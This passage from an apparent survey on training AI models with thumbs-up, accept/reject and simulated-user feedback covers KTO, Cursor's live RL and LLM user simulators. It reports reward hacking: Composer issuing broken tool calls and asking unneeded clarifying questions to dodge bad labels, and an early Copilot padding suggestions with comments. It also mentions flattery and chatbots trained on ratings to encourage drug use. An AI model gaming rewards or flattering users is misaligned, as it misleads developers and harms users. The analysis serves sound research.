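where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A "good" pushes the reply's r above the reference point, and a "bad" pushes it below. If the chatbot makes a good reply more likely by some crude change that affects many other replies, z rises too and the loss hardly improves. It has to learn what distinguishes the good reply.

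KTO has no separate term for helpfulness or safety. A designer has to balance β, which affects how far the chatbot moves from its starting version, and the weights λ_D and λ_U on good and bad labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that the good labels have between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. If there are ten bad labels for every good one, each good label should count 10 to 15 times as much as each bad one.

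In one test, a model trained with KTO after 90% of the good examples were discarded at random still outperformed one trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard method, on the complete pairs. Another test kept only one reply per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. KTO's replies beat a fixed set of reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO, though the margins of error, nearly 4 points each, overlap.

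These results show that a chatbot can learn from unpaired labels. They are weaker evidence about learning from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the labels came from existing comparison datasets and the missing ones were missing at random. Whether users react depends on the reply, the topic and the moment, and larger weights don't correct for that. If a developer counted silence as "bad" and users gave hearts as rarely as Meta's did, every heart, even one for a farewell, would need about 1,000 times the weight of a silence, far beyond the ratio that Ethayarajh and colleagues tested.

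KTO gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict the model. Suppose a 200-token reply is labeled "good", but training has made each token 18% less likely. With β = 0.1 and z near 0, the label has only about 7% of its maximum effect. That helps if the user clicked the wrong button. But if the reply was good in a way that is hard for the model to learn, KTO makes little use of a valuable label.

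A later method, Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), takes the opposite approach. It treats r as the score of a classifier that separates thumbs-up from thumbs-down, and trains it with the usual logarithmic loss (*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, 2026). In the same example, the label would keep about 98% of its maximum effect. The paper presents this as an advantage because the model keeps learning from difficult examples. When Ethayarajh and colleagues tried a logarithmic loss in KTO, scores fell by 11 points on a mathematics test and 9 on a reasoning test. BCO probably suits clean labels better than stray clicks, but neither result settles this because the surrounding methods differ.

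*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies KTO's loss to diffusion language models, which fill in a whole text gradually instead of writing it word by word.

### Accept or reject in code editors

Programming tools get a more frequent yes or no. An editor suggests some code, and the programmer either accepts it or carries on typing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe an autocomplete model, released in September 2025, that handles over 400 million requests a day. In simplified form, its reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

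$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore gets the most reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The designer can choose this threshold directly, which is easier than guessing a weight. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement was almost entirely in fewer interruptions.

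Developers must still decide how to label a suggestion that gets no response. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open reproduction of this kind of training, counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer hasn't pressed Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who reads slowly or answers the phone therefore produces the same label as one who dislikes the code.

Acceptance can also be the wrong target. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that optimising Copilot for acceptance could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub started to also count how many accepted characters stay in the code. When it trained the model by reinforcement learning, it rewarded the quality, relevance and helpfulness of the code instead of users' live reactions. This did not prevent reward hacking, as an early version wrote overlong suggestions full of comments, which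 GitHub had to penalise.

In March 2026, the makers of Cursor extended live training to Composer, an agent that edits whole projects. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which they collect users' responses to the current model, turn them into rewards, update the model, test it and release it again. In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

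Composer learned two ways to avoid bad labels. The first involved tool calls, the fixed-format instructions it issues to read files or run commands. The training program originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Discarding an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0. An option worth 0 was useful in the autocomplete model, which could make no suggestion when unsure, but in Composer it made a broken call better than a real attempt at a task it would probably fail. The developers fixed this by counting broken calls as bad.

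Composer also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Its editing rate fell sharply until the developers noticed and changed the reward. Thumbs-up data had the opposite effect on Meta's characters. Classifiers scored their questions lower because a missing thumbs-up counted against a reply, whereas a missing edit did not count against Composer.

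Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that live users make it harder for a model to get away with reward hacking, because people trying to finish their work complain when it cheats. This is plausible for a broken tool call, which leaves the task undone. It is much less convincing for flattery, which GPT-4o's test users liked, or for faulty code that the programmer accepts and keeps without yet noticing the fault.

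## Programs in place of people in games and robot tasks

Griffith, Yamagata, Li and their colleagues all tested their methods with a *simulated evaluator*, a program that labels an agent's actions in place of a person. Researchers call it an *oracle* if it computes the labels from a known good policy or from the true reward. In a direct comparison on Pac-Man, ordinary volunteers taught the agent better than an oracle did.

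### How to build an evaluator

The easiest evaluator to write measures distance to the goal. In the corridor, it outputs "good" when a step brings the agent closer to square 5 and "bad" otherwise, much like the simulated human in the DQN-TAMER experiments. This rule fails when the agent has to move away from the goal before it can reach it. In Mountain Car, for example, it would output "bad" when the car backs up the opposite hill to gain speed.

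A researcher who already has a good policy π* can compare each action with it:

$$f(s,a) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } a = \pi^*(s) \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Griffith's simulated trainers worked this way, with a hand-made policy for the small games and a learned one for the larger Frogger.

The labels can also come from the reward itself. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) cut recordings of an agent into 50-step clips and add up the discounted reward in each. They divide the range of these totals into ten intervals of equal width, and each clip's interval gives its rating from 1 to 10. Using two intervals instead would give the labels "good" and "bad".

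The designer also has to choose which quantity the program gives as feedback. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, included Deep TAMER in a test with a simulated teacher. TAMER is designed on the assumption that a person judges an action's long-term effects, so they gave Deep TAMER the action values of a fully trained agent instead of immediate rewards. This was fair to Deep TAMER, but it also meant that the program's labels fit that assumption, which a real trainer's labels may not.

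The program can easily imitate errors and gaps in human feedback by flipping each label with probability 1 − C and withholding it with probability 1 − L. Metz and colleagues prefer to add random noise to the returns before the program compares two clips. If the noise on each return has a standard deviation of 5, the program puts clips worth 50 and 52 in the wrong order 39% of the time, but clips worth 50 and 70 only 0.2% of the time. This is more realistic than flipping labels at random, since a person is much more likely to confuse two similar clips than a good run and a crash.

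### Why researchers use them

Metz and colleagues say they simulate feedback for scale and reproducibility. Simulation saves people a lot of time. Muslimani and Taylor compared four algorithms on nine tasks, with and without their own addition, and ran each combination five times, for a total of 360 training runs. In their study with people, a session covered two runs and took 1 to 1.5 hours. At that rate, 360 runs would take 180 to 270 hours of labelling, or longer if any runs needed more labels than the easy tasks in that study.

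A program also allows experiments that are impossible with people. It can be set to give correct feedback exactly 55% of the time, or to give the same labels to four competing algorithms without learning anything in between.

But an oracle requires a task that someone has already solved, or at least written a reward for. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi list grid worlds and small versions of Pac-Man among the most common test tasks in this field. An agent could learn these tasks without human advice, so they are convenient for measuring how much the advice speeds up learning. They are much less useful for finding out what people would add where no good reward exists.

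### Twenty-six people and one oracle

Griffith and colleagues had tested Advise only with a program. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tried it with 26 volunteers from a university campus. The volunteers played Pac-Man for five minutes and then judged recorded games on small boards. Pac-Man paused briefly after each move, and the volunteer could press one key for "correct action", another for "bad action", or neither.

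Cederborg and colleagues had played the recorded games themselves, so every volunteer judged the same moves. They also built an oracle to label these moves, by running Q-learning until it produced a policy that always won. The oracle gave a move positive feedback if it matched this policy and negative feedback if it didn't. It gave no feedback if that move in that position had never come up in its training.

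They then trained agents on each set of labels for 1,000 games, with C fixed at 0.7 for every teacher. A win was again worth 500 points and each food pellet 10. Agents eventually learn these boards without any help, so the researchers averaged the score over all 1,000 games, where a higher average means faster learning.

| Source of the labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
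| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| People, told nothing about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People, told that silence means "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| People, told that silence means "could do better" | 459 | 410 |

The oracle's labels raised the score by 18 points on each board, while the volunteers' labels raised it by 36 and 59 points. Cederborg and colleagues had expected people to do worse than the oracle.

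In individual labels, the oracle criticised moves that were good ways to win but differed from what its own policy would have done, whereas people could approve of several strategies. The oracle was reliable in emergencies, when only one move could save Pac-Man from the ghost.

The formula in Advise shows why such criticism hurts. With C = 0.7, it gives an unlabelled move a 50% chance of being good, and a single "bad" label lowers this to 30%. If the recorded player took a good route that the oracle's policy doesn't use, the agent will rate that route below untried moves, including fatal ones.

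The reported margins of error are small, at most 4 points for people without instructions about silence. But they were calculated as if the 30 training runs per volunteer were independent, and those runs share the same labels. Even if all the variation came from differences between volunteers, the standard error for people would be about 3 points on the first board and 11 on the second, so leads of 18 and 41 points would still be clear.

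The comparison is weaker on the oracle side because it used only one oracle. A different winning policy might have agreed more often with the recorded games. An oracle that praised every move whose action value was close to the maximum would avoid the problem, and it might well have beaten the volunteers. So the result shows that a common way of building an oracle can underestimate what people contribute, but not that people are better teachers than any program.

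### What the volunteers' silence meant

The volunteers gave no label to about 30% of moves. Cederborg and colleagues tried counting these silences as "good", as "bad" or as nothing, and "good" worked best. This held even for volunteers who had been told that silence would count as criticism of Pac-Man's move. To collect those labels, the researchers showed people mirror images of games they had already judged, so the moves were the same but looked new.

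Counting silence as praise may have helped because of the moves in the recordings, rather than because the volunteers silently approved of them. Labelling every recorded move "good" also worked better than labelling every one "bad", with no human judgement involved. The recorded players sometimes won, while random play almost always loses, so a recorded move was usually better than an untried one.

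The instructions changed how useful the labels were. When people were told that silence meant "no mistake", the scores fell to about the oracle's level, perhaps because people stopped praising moves that were merely acceptable. A simulated evaluator can't help settle what people mean by silence. The oracle's silences depended on which positions had appeared in its training, and if a program withholds labels at random, its silences carry no information.

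### Risks, and how to test for them

If a program computes its labels from the environment reward, the labels and the reward favor the same behavior. In the simplest case, the feedback H equals the reward R, so the weighted sum R + wH is (1 + w)R, and every feedback weight leads to the same best policy. Labels of +1 and −1 can still trap an agent in loops, so a badly chosen weight can do harm. But the feedback adds no information beyond the reward, so a method loses nothing by fading it out or overruling it. In the boat race, an oracle based on points would also have given the boat positive labels for hitting targets.

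A better test uses two rewards. The agent learns from a reward that omits something, such as a glass beside the robot arm's path, while the program gives feedback based on the complete reward. The researchers also score the agent by the complete reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used this kind of design to study reward hacking. Varying w in such an experiment would show when a method wrongly overrides the evaluator's feedback.

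Cederborg and colleagues note that a person's errors may not be independent, because someone who misjudges a move once may be more likely to misjudge it again. Suppose C is 0.8 and an agent receives 11 labels for one action. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 1.2% of the time. If each person just repeats their first judgement, it is wrong 20% of the time. Advise would make this worse, because 11 identical wrong labels would give it odds of about four million to one in favour of the mistake.

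Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, show the difference mathematically for their method R4, which learns from ratings of whole clips. If c is a noisy rating with average μ, and R̂ is the model's prediction, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat R - c)^2\big] = (\hat R - \mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(c)$$

Only the first term depends on the prediction, so the model learns the average rating. It can still rank the clips correctly if better clips get higher ratings on average. Flipping labels at random with C above 0.5 always meets this condition, so such a simulation tests how much noise slows learning, but not what happens when a person consistently prefers the worse clip.

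Researchers can easily test this by having the program set once, for each state and action, whether its label will be wrong, and keep that setting for the whole run. They can then compare the result with a run at the same C in which the program draws errors anew for each label.

An oracle with a fixed policy gives an action the same label in the first episode and the last, whereas real trainers respond to how the agent has been behaving and may also respond to what they believe about it. The human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities significantly affect their preferences, and that simple interventions can change those beliefs. For example, someone might prefer that a clumsy robot take a long detour around a cliff but that a skilled one take the short path.

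Researchers can test whether a ranking of methods depends on the assumption that labels never change by repeating the simulation with labels based on the advantage under the agent's current policy. If a different method then performs best, the original ranking depended on that assumption.

Advise and CANDERE-COACH both received the test's true noise level, which a designer working with a real trainer wouldn't know. Cederborg and colleagues handled this better by using C = 0.7 for every teacher and choosing the other settings from runs without a teacher.

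Kim and colleagues chose a feedback weight of 0.3 because it performed best of the five they tried, then tested it further with brain recordings from the same dataset. They trained each person's decoder only on other people's recordings, but they don't describe separating the data this way when choosing the weight. Even if all five weights worked equally well, the best of five noisy results would be about 1.2 standard errors above the true value on average. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing settings with one group of trainers and reporting results from another. When a program replaces the trainers, they can choose the settings at C = 0.8 and report results at all other noise levels without changing them.

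### Recordings of one robot, used to judge another

The brain recordings that Kim and colleagues replayed to their robot arm came from *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials* (Ehrlich and Cheng, 2018). In each trial, a square appeared at the left, right or top of a screen, and the participant pressed the matching arrow key. A small humanoid robot then turned its head toward the square or in a wrong direction. It turned the wrong way in 20% or 50% of trials, depending on the block. Each participant completed 500 trials.

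A second version replaced the robot with a cursor moving on the screen but kept the same timing, targets and instructions. A classifier could tell right moves from wrong ones with an average accuracy of 91% for the cursor, but only 69% for the robot's head. Accuracy still fell significantly when Ehrlich and Cheng trained a classifier on one version and used it on the other, and they advise against doing so without recalibration.

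A robot arm carrying an object across a cluttered table differs from a turning head much more than the cursor did. A head turn is right or wrong at a definite moment, so the software can cut the recording around that moment. An arm moves continuously, and a person watching may decide only gradually that it's heading for an obstacle.

Kim and colleagues write that their software streamed the recordings one after another while the arm trained for 250,000 steps. At one recording per step, it would have played each of a person's 500 trials 500 times. If the recordings played in a fixed order, the feedback was unrelated to the arm's actions. The software may instead have decided whether each action was a mistake, then picked a matching recording of someone watching a mistake or a correct action. In that case, the software's rule for identifying mistakes evaluated the arm's actions, and the recordings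 only added realistic noise.

The earlier study by Kim and colleagues describes the recordings only as "time-aligned". The success rate in that study rose from 0% to 39% late in training, which would be surprising if the feedback carried no information. But no person judged the arm in either study, so neither can show that people's brain signals contain useful judgements of its movements.

The researchers could help separate the two explanations by shuffling the recordings and training the arm again. If the arm learned just as fast, the improvement would have to come from something other than the judgements, such as extra randomness in the reward. Slower learning would mean that the matching rule had caused the improvement, and the study would then be a reasonable test of how much decoder noise the algorithm can tolerate.

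### A crowd against a program

The most detailed comparison of human and program labels is in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024). They trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk or run. The feedback was a choice between two clips, or a tie, so the results may not carry over exactly to yes-or-no labels on single actions. A crowd of 2,033 people gave about 280,000 judgements, 50 for each pair of clips, and the majority decided the label. The program always chose the clip with more task reward.

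The table shows performance relative to an agent that learned from the task reward directly, so 1 means equally good.

| Stage | Labels from | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round only, identical clips | People | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Program | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Full training, until the last labels | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Program | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Full training, after the last labels | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
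| | Program | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

In the first round, people and the program judged the same clips, and people's labels produced better agents on all three tasks. The figure was still moving at random, so one clip might earn slightly more reward than another by chance. The program picked a winner every time, while people often called a tie. Metcalf and colleagues think these ties explain the early advantage.

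The program's labels were better at the end, especially for standing. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people found it harder to guide the figure once both clips looked close to the target. That's plausible, but the scoring also favoured the program, because both its labels and the final score came from the task reward. If people had a slightly different idea of good standing, the agent would have lost points for learning it.

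The crowd's behaviour also creates a problem for methods that judge labels by how much people agree. Agreement rose during training from almost none to moderate, yet the agents trained on people's labels fell behind. In the first round, agents trained on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement did worse than agents trained on 100 random pairs at standing (0.55 against 0.66) and walking (0.56 against 0.87), but slightly better at running (1.08 against 1.01). Keeping only the clearest labels may discard the ties that made people's labels useful.

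### R4 with real and simulated ratings

Kharyal and colleagues found a much smaller difference. R4 takes one clip from each rating class, predicts their returns, ranks the predictions and adjusts the reward model until the ranks match the ratings. Eight people rated clips of one or both of two simulated robots, an arm that reaches for a target (Reacher) and a one-legged hopper. The researchers trained five reward models on 100 ratings per person per task.

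The program gave similar ratings to clips with similar returns, but people often didn't. People used from 4 to 12 rating classes, and some put only one clip in a class. Still, in Reacher, agents trained on human ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones. R4 also beat an older rating method in Reacher with both kinds of ratings. With human ratings, the average return was −27.7 for R4 and −44.6 for the older method.

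The study's design probably explains some of this agreement. The researchers told participants what good and bad behaviour looked like and encouraged them to skip clips they were unsure about. Six of the eight participants had a background in AI, machine learning or reinforcement learning. They all rated a fixed set of recordings, so their standards couldn't shift as a learner improved. These choices are sensible for a first test, but they make people behave more like the program.

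The 16-person study by Muslimani and Taylor has a similar strength and weakness. In a task where a cart swings up a pole and balances it, their method performed about as well with 12 human teachers as with a simulated one, and it beat the standard method with both. But Muslimani and Taylor advised participants to prefer the clip in which the pole swung higher, which is close to a rule a programmer might have written.

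### Which claims need people

Muslimani and Taylor also surveyed 45 papers from 2012 to 2024 on learning from preferences, leaving out work on language models. They count 22 that tested their method with people other than the authors. One paper seems to appear twice in their list, once as having done this and once as not, so the count could be off by one. Among the studies that gave a number, the median was about 19 participants. Only 41% of the studies with people included any non-experts. These papers mostly use comparisons between clips, so the share could differ for yes-or-no feedback.

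The other half can still support many useful claims. A program is enough to show that an algorithm tolerates 20% random errors, that late labels slow it down, or that it falls into a loop above a certain weight. For these claims, a program is better than people because the researchers can set the error rate and repeat the run hundreds of times. A simulation can also rule a method out. If an algorithm fails with labels that meet all its assumptions, there's little reason to expect it to work with real ones.

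Claims about which of two methods is better are less certain. The rankings carried over from programs to people in Reacher and in the pole task, but both tests involved few people and detailed instructions. Claims about absolute performance are weaker still, because an oracle's result is not a reliable upper or lower limit on the result with people. The Pac-Man oracle underestimated the benefit of human feedback, while the program that labelled the standing figure overestimated the final result by more than half (0.96 against 0.61).

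A simulation needs facts about people that only people can supply, such as how often they respond, which mistakes they repeat, what their silence means and whether their standards change as the agent improves. The right feedback weight depends on these facts whenever a person wants something that the reward leaves out. Metz and colleagues likewise call for human studies to find realistic values for the biases in each type of feedback.

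One compromise is to collect human labels once and build the simulated evaluator from them. Such an evaluator would have realistic ties, habits and repeated mistakes. But its data would cover only the clips that people saw, and an agent that learns something new will soon behave in ways those clips don't show. Kharyal and colleagues have released their participants' ratings without rescaling them, so other researchers can check whether a noise model reproduces how real people rate.

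## Language models in place of users

A simulated evaluator for a robot arm only has to label what the arm did, but a program that replaces a chatbot's user has to write the user's messages as well as judge the chatbot's replies. Researchers now usually use a second language model for this, and treat its approval, objections or silence as the user's feedback.

### How a model plays a user

The easiest way to simulate a user is to prompt a language model. In *Interactive Visual Gym*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) made simulated users for assistants that watch someone cook, do housework or change phone settings. The prompt sets each user's skill, trust in AI, working speed and tolerance for interruptions. The simulated user can accept the assistant's advice, reject it, ask for an explanation, question whether it's correct, or say nothing. At set points, a separate program takes over the user's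 actions and makes a mistake, such as skipping a step, for the assistant to catch.

Another method is to train a model on real chat logs with the roles swapped, so that it learns to write the user's messages. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026), the simulator also writes a hidden evaluation of the assistant's last reply before each message. The evaluation contains a short thought, a rating from 1 to 5, a note on whether the reply followed the instructions, a reaction (critique, praise or neutral) and a few words on what was good or bad.

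Real logs contain no such evaluations, so Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, wrote them for the training data, inferring each one from the user's next message. It marked 14% of the reactions as critique, 1% as praise and 85% as neutral, close to the proportions that *WildReward* found in the same collection of conversations.

A developer can use the simulator's rating directly as the reward for each reply, or have a separate judge model score the conversation. The developer can also reduce the ratings to thumbs-up and thumbs-down and train on those with a method such as KTO.

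### Objecting when people object

A simulator can write convincing messages and still give misleading labels. For feedback, what matters is whether it objects at the same moments as real users, as often as they do, and for the same reasons. Suppose real users object to 100 out of 1,000 replies, and the simulator objects to 80, of which 60 are among those 100. Its *recall*, the share of real objections it reproduces, is 60%. Its *precision*, the share of its own objections that match a real one, is 75%. The two also give its rate of objecting:

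$$\frac{\text{simulated objections}}{\text{real objections}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

The ratio here is 0.8. A ratio of 1 would mean that the simulator objects as often as people do, but not necessarily to the right replies.

*VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for simulating customers, measures realism by having a language model check whether each message fits the profile, goal and knowledge in the simulator's own prompt. A simulated customer could pass this check every time without objecting where a real one would.

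Naous and colleagues tested the timing of simulated users' objections on 4,000 WildChat conversations held out of training. At each of 9,484 points, they gave the simulator the real conversation so far and had it write the user's next message. Gemini then classified each message as an objection or not. They compared simulators based on Google's Gemma 3 models, some only prompted and others trained to write hidden evaluations. The last column of the table comes from a separate set of 909 conversations that people had rated.

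| Simulator | Recall | Precision | Objections relative to real users | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 65% | 100% | 0.65 | – |
| Gemma 4B, prompted | 42% | 91% | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 4B, trained | 55% | 92% | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 12B, prompted | 51% | 100% | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 12B, trained | 60% | 93% | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 27B, prompted | 60% | 92% | 0.65 | 0.34 |
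| Gemma 27B, trained | 56% | 93% | 0.60 | 0.38 |

Every simulator in the table missed more than a third of the real objections. Simulators can also object too often. A prompted version of another model, Qwen2.5-14B, objected almost twice as often as the real users, and only 38% of its objections matched theirs.

Training helped the two smaller Gemma models but slightly lowered the recall of the largest. Naous and colleagues suggest that writing out thoughts makes a simulator more cautious about objecting. Consistent with this, a 12B model trained to write only a rating matched real objections better than one that wrote the full evaluation.

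The precision figures are probably too favourable for ordinary use. The researchers chose half of the test conversations because they contained an objection, so real users objected at 37% of the test points, compared with 14% in the full data. Based on the published figures, the trained 12B model objected at about 3% of the points where the real user didn't. If its error rates stayed the same when users objected at 14% of points, its precision would fall from 93% to about 78%.

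The simulators also received a Gemini-written summary of what the user wanted from the whole conversation. The summary may have hinted at later complaints, and the trained models matched real objections less well without it. Gemini had a further advantage as a simulator, because it had also labelled the real reactions and judged the simulated ones.

The ratings are the weakest part of the evidence. WildChat's users didn't rate their conversations, so Gemini estimated the ratings used in that test. On conversations that people did rate, the trained simulators' ratings had correlations of 0.38 to 0.40 with the human ratings. These were higher than the prompted versions' correlations, but the difference was not statistically significant for the largest model. A correlation of 0.4 is low enough that an assistant could score well with the simulator without satisfying people.

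### Objecting for the same reasons

In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a system of the same name that turns a user's corrections into lasting rules for an AI agent, without retraining the underlying model. They needed many corrections, so they had a language model play users with fixed private preferences. At each turn, the model interprets the conversation, looks for preferences that apply, decides whether to correct the agent, and checks for anything it has missed. They checked the reasons for the corrections as well as their timing.

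The test of this procedure used 790 moments from the work of five AI researchers, who had corrected the agent at 357 of them and let it continue at the other 433. The simulator also corrected the agent at 95% of the moments where the researchers had, and it stayed silent at 94% of the others. But its correction expressed the same preference as the researcher's at only 67% of the corrected moments, so at roughly 28% it objected for a different reason.

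A yes-or-no label doesn't record the reason for a judgment. If a person dislikes an answer because it is too long, and the language model simulating that person rates it bad because it cites no source, both labels are "bad". An agent trained on the simulated labels might then learn to add sources, which would make its answers even longer.

The 95% and 94% also make the simulator look more reliable than it would be in normal work, because almost half of the test moments were real corrections. If a researcher corrected the agent at only one moment in twenty, then over 1,000 moments the simulator would reproduce about 48 of the 50 corrections but add 57 of its own. More than half of its corrections would then come at moments when the researcher had no complaint. The 433 silent moments were matched to the corrections, so they may have been unusually easy to mistake for moments that needed correcting,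 and the simulator might do better on ordinary ones.

The main experiments used three invented users rather than these five researchers. In one test, the agent broke at least one of a user's preferences on 35% of questions with TellOnce and 74% with the best competing method. The same model, GPT-6 Luna, played the users, extracted the rules and scored the violations. Since all the methods relied on it, the comparison between them seems more trustworthy than the violation rates, which could be higher with people who express themselves less clearly.

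### Easier customers than people

If simulated users are more patient and better organised than real ones, an assistant tested with them will look better than it is. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and shop customers. They kept the agent and the 165 tasks the same and had 451 people and 31 language models act as the customers.

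The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, in up to 77.8% of tasks. The simulators tended to give all the details at once, while people often started with fewer. When GPT-4o simulated the user, 1% of its messages were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% of people's messages. When something went wrong, people were more likely to blame the agent, while simulators often politely tried another approach.

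The people were also playing a role and had no real flight to lose, so real customers might be even less patient. But some simulators were closer to people than others. Zhou, Sun and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty and compared the agent's success rates at each level. The rates differed by about 8 percentage points on average between separate groups of people, and by 9.6 between GPT-4o and people. GPT-4o therefore predicted the agent's success almost as well as another group of people did, even though its messages were unusually polite and wordy.

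The choice of simulator alone can also change an agent's measured success rate. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept the agent fixed and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. A developer who changes simulators between two tests could easily mistake the difference for an improvement in the agent.

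*Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes earlier work by Naous and colleagues in which more realistic simulators lowered the assistant's measured performance. This fits the τ-bench result, but a lower score doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic. Naous and colleagues introduced UserLM, a model trained to write users' messages. When a version of it was tested on τ-bench, the agent did worse with it than with people. But UserLM sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent, and it sounded certain about ten times as often as people did. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute the agent's low success rate to UserLM's difficulty in following complex role-play instructions.

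Telling GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in the study made some of its habits more human but worsened the overall match. The gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 percentage points in a small test of 50 tasks.

A simulator's average error can also hide large errors for some groups of users. Li, Wang and colleagues report that simulators represent some demographic groups and dialects less faithfully than others. Suppose a simulator overstates an assistant's success by 5 points for 90% of users and by 25 points for the other 10%. The average error is only 7 points, so a developer might accept the simulator without noticing how poorly the assistant serves the smaller group. The τ-bench study doesn't rule this out, because its participants were mostly English speakers in the United States.

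Simulated customers also rated the service differently from people. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 55% of the rating scale for how human the agent seemed and by 18% for the overall score, but slightly lower for task success. A training method that compares several replies would cancel a uniform bias, but an uneven one favours whichever qualities the simulator overrates.

The environment reward didn't match people's judgement either. τ-bench gives a reward of 1 if the final database is exactly right and 0 if it isn't. People judged 71% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful. The share was about the same for conversations with a reward of 1, 33% of which they judged to be failures or only partial successes. Part of the mismatch comes from known errors in the benchmark, and customers can't always see that an agent has changed the wrong record. But a simulator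 built to agree with this reward would still have missed most of what people thought of the service.

### AlpacaFarm and deliberate noise

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to train on simulated feedback, aimed to let researchers compare training methods without paying people for every experiment. Its simulated annotators read two answers to the same instruction and chose the better one. It deliberately made these annotators less consistent. A thousand choices cost $6, about a fiftieth of the price of human ones.

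With a single prompt, GPT-4's choices matched the majority choice of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person's choices. But GPT-4's choices were much more consistent than people's. Dubois and colleagues therefore used 13 simulated annotators, with different models and prompts, and flipped a quarter of the choices at random during training.

The noise changed the conclusion about how long to train. A model trained with human choices improved at first, then got worse as further training raised its score from the reward model. The noisy annotators reproduced this decline, but the single GPT-4 prompt did not, so a researcher relying on that prompt would have concluded that much longer training was safe.

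AlpacaFarm also ranked methods well. Dubois and colleagues measured each model's *win rate*, the share of instructions on which judges preferred its answer to a reference model's. The ranking of models in simulation correlated at 0.98 with the ranking when people supplied the training choices and judged the results. The correlation was 0.94 without existing models such as GPT-4, which were easy to rank.

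The noisy annotators were a poor substitute for people when the aim was to train a good model. People judged models trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on choices from different sources:

| Source of the training choices | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| 13 simulated annotators with added noise | 43% |
| A single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
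| People | 55% |

Training on the noisy choices raised the win rate from 37% to 47% according to the simulated judges, but people saw no improvement. A simulator can therefore rank methods correctly and still be wrong about whether a particular model has improved. Making a simulator as noisy as people is also not always best, since the noise helped researchers predict the results of training on human feedback but made the trained model worse.

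This result is from 2023 and covers only short instructions, comparisons instead of yes-or-no labels, and one small starting model. It also remains a problem to check a model with the simulator that trained it. In *Interactive Visual Gym*, Zheng and colleagues trained a cooking assistant with a user played by Gemini 3.7 Flash. The assistant's success rate rose by 8.9 percentage points on new scenarios with the same simulated user, but by only 3.3 in a separate evaluation with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some of the larger gain may be specific to the simulator used in training, though the experiment was small.

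Naous and colleagues tested whether a user simulator produces a better assistant when its ratings agree more closely with people's. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, using the simulator's ratings as the reward. The share of checklist requirements the model met rose from 28.8% to 40.5% with a prompted simulator and to 41.4% with a trained one. The two assistants performed almost equally well, even though the trained simulator's ratings had agreed much better with people's.

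Using the simulator's ratings as the reward gave similar results to using a separate judge model, with less than half the computation. The experiment shows that simulated ratings can teach a small model to follow instructions. However, Gemini scored the checklists and no users tried the finished assistants, so the experiment does not show that people would approve of the model's replies.

### Training a chatbot to please simulated users

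Some experiments would be unethical with real users. Testing whether thumbs-up ratings can teach a chatbot to encourage drug use, for example, would risk exposing people to that encouragement. Williams and Carroll used simulated users instead.

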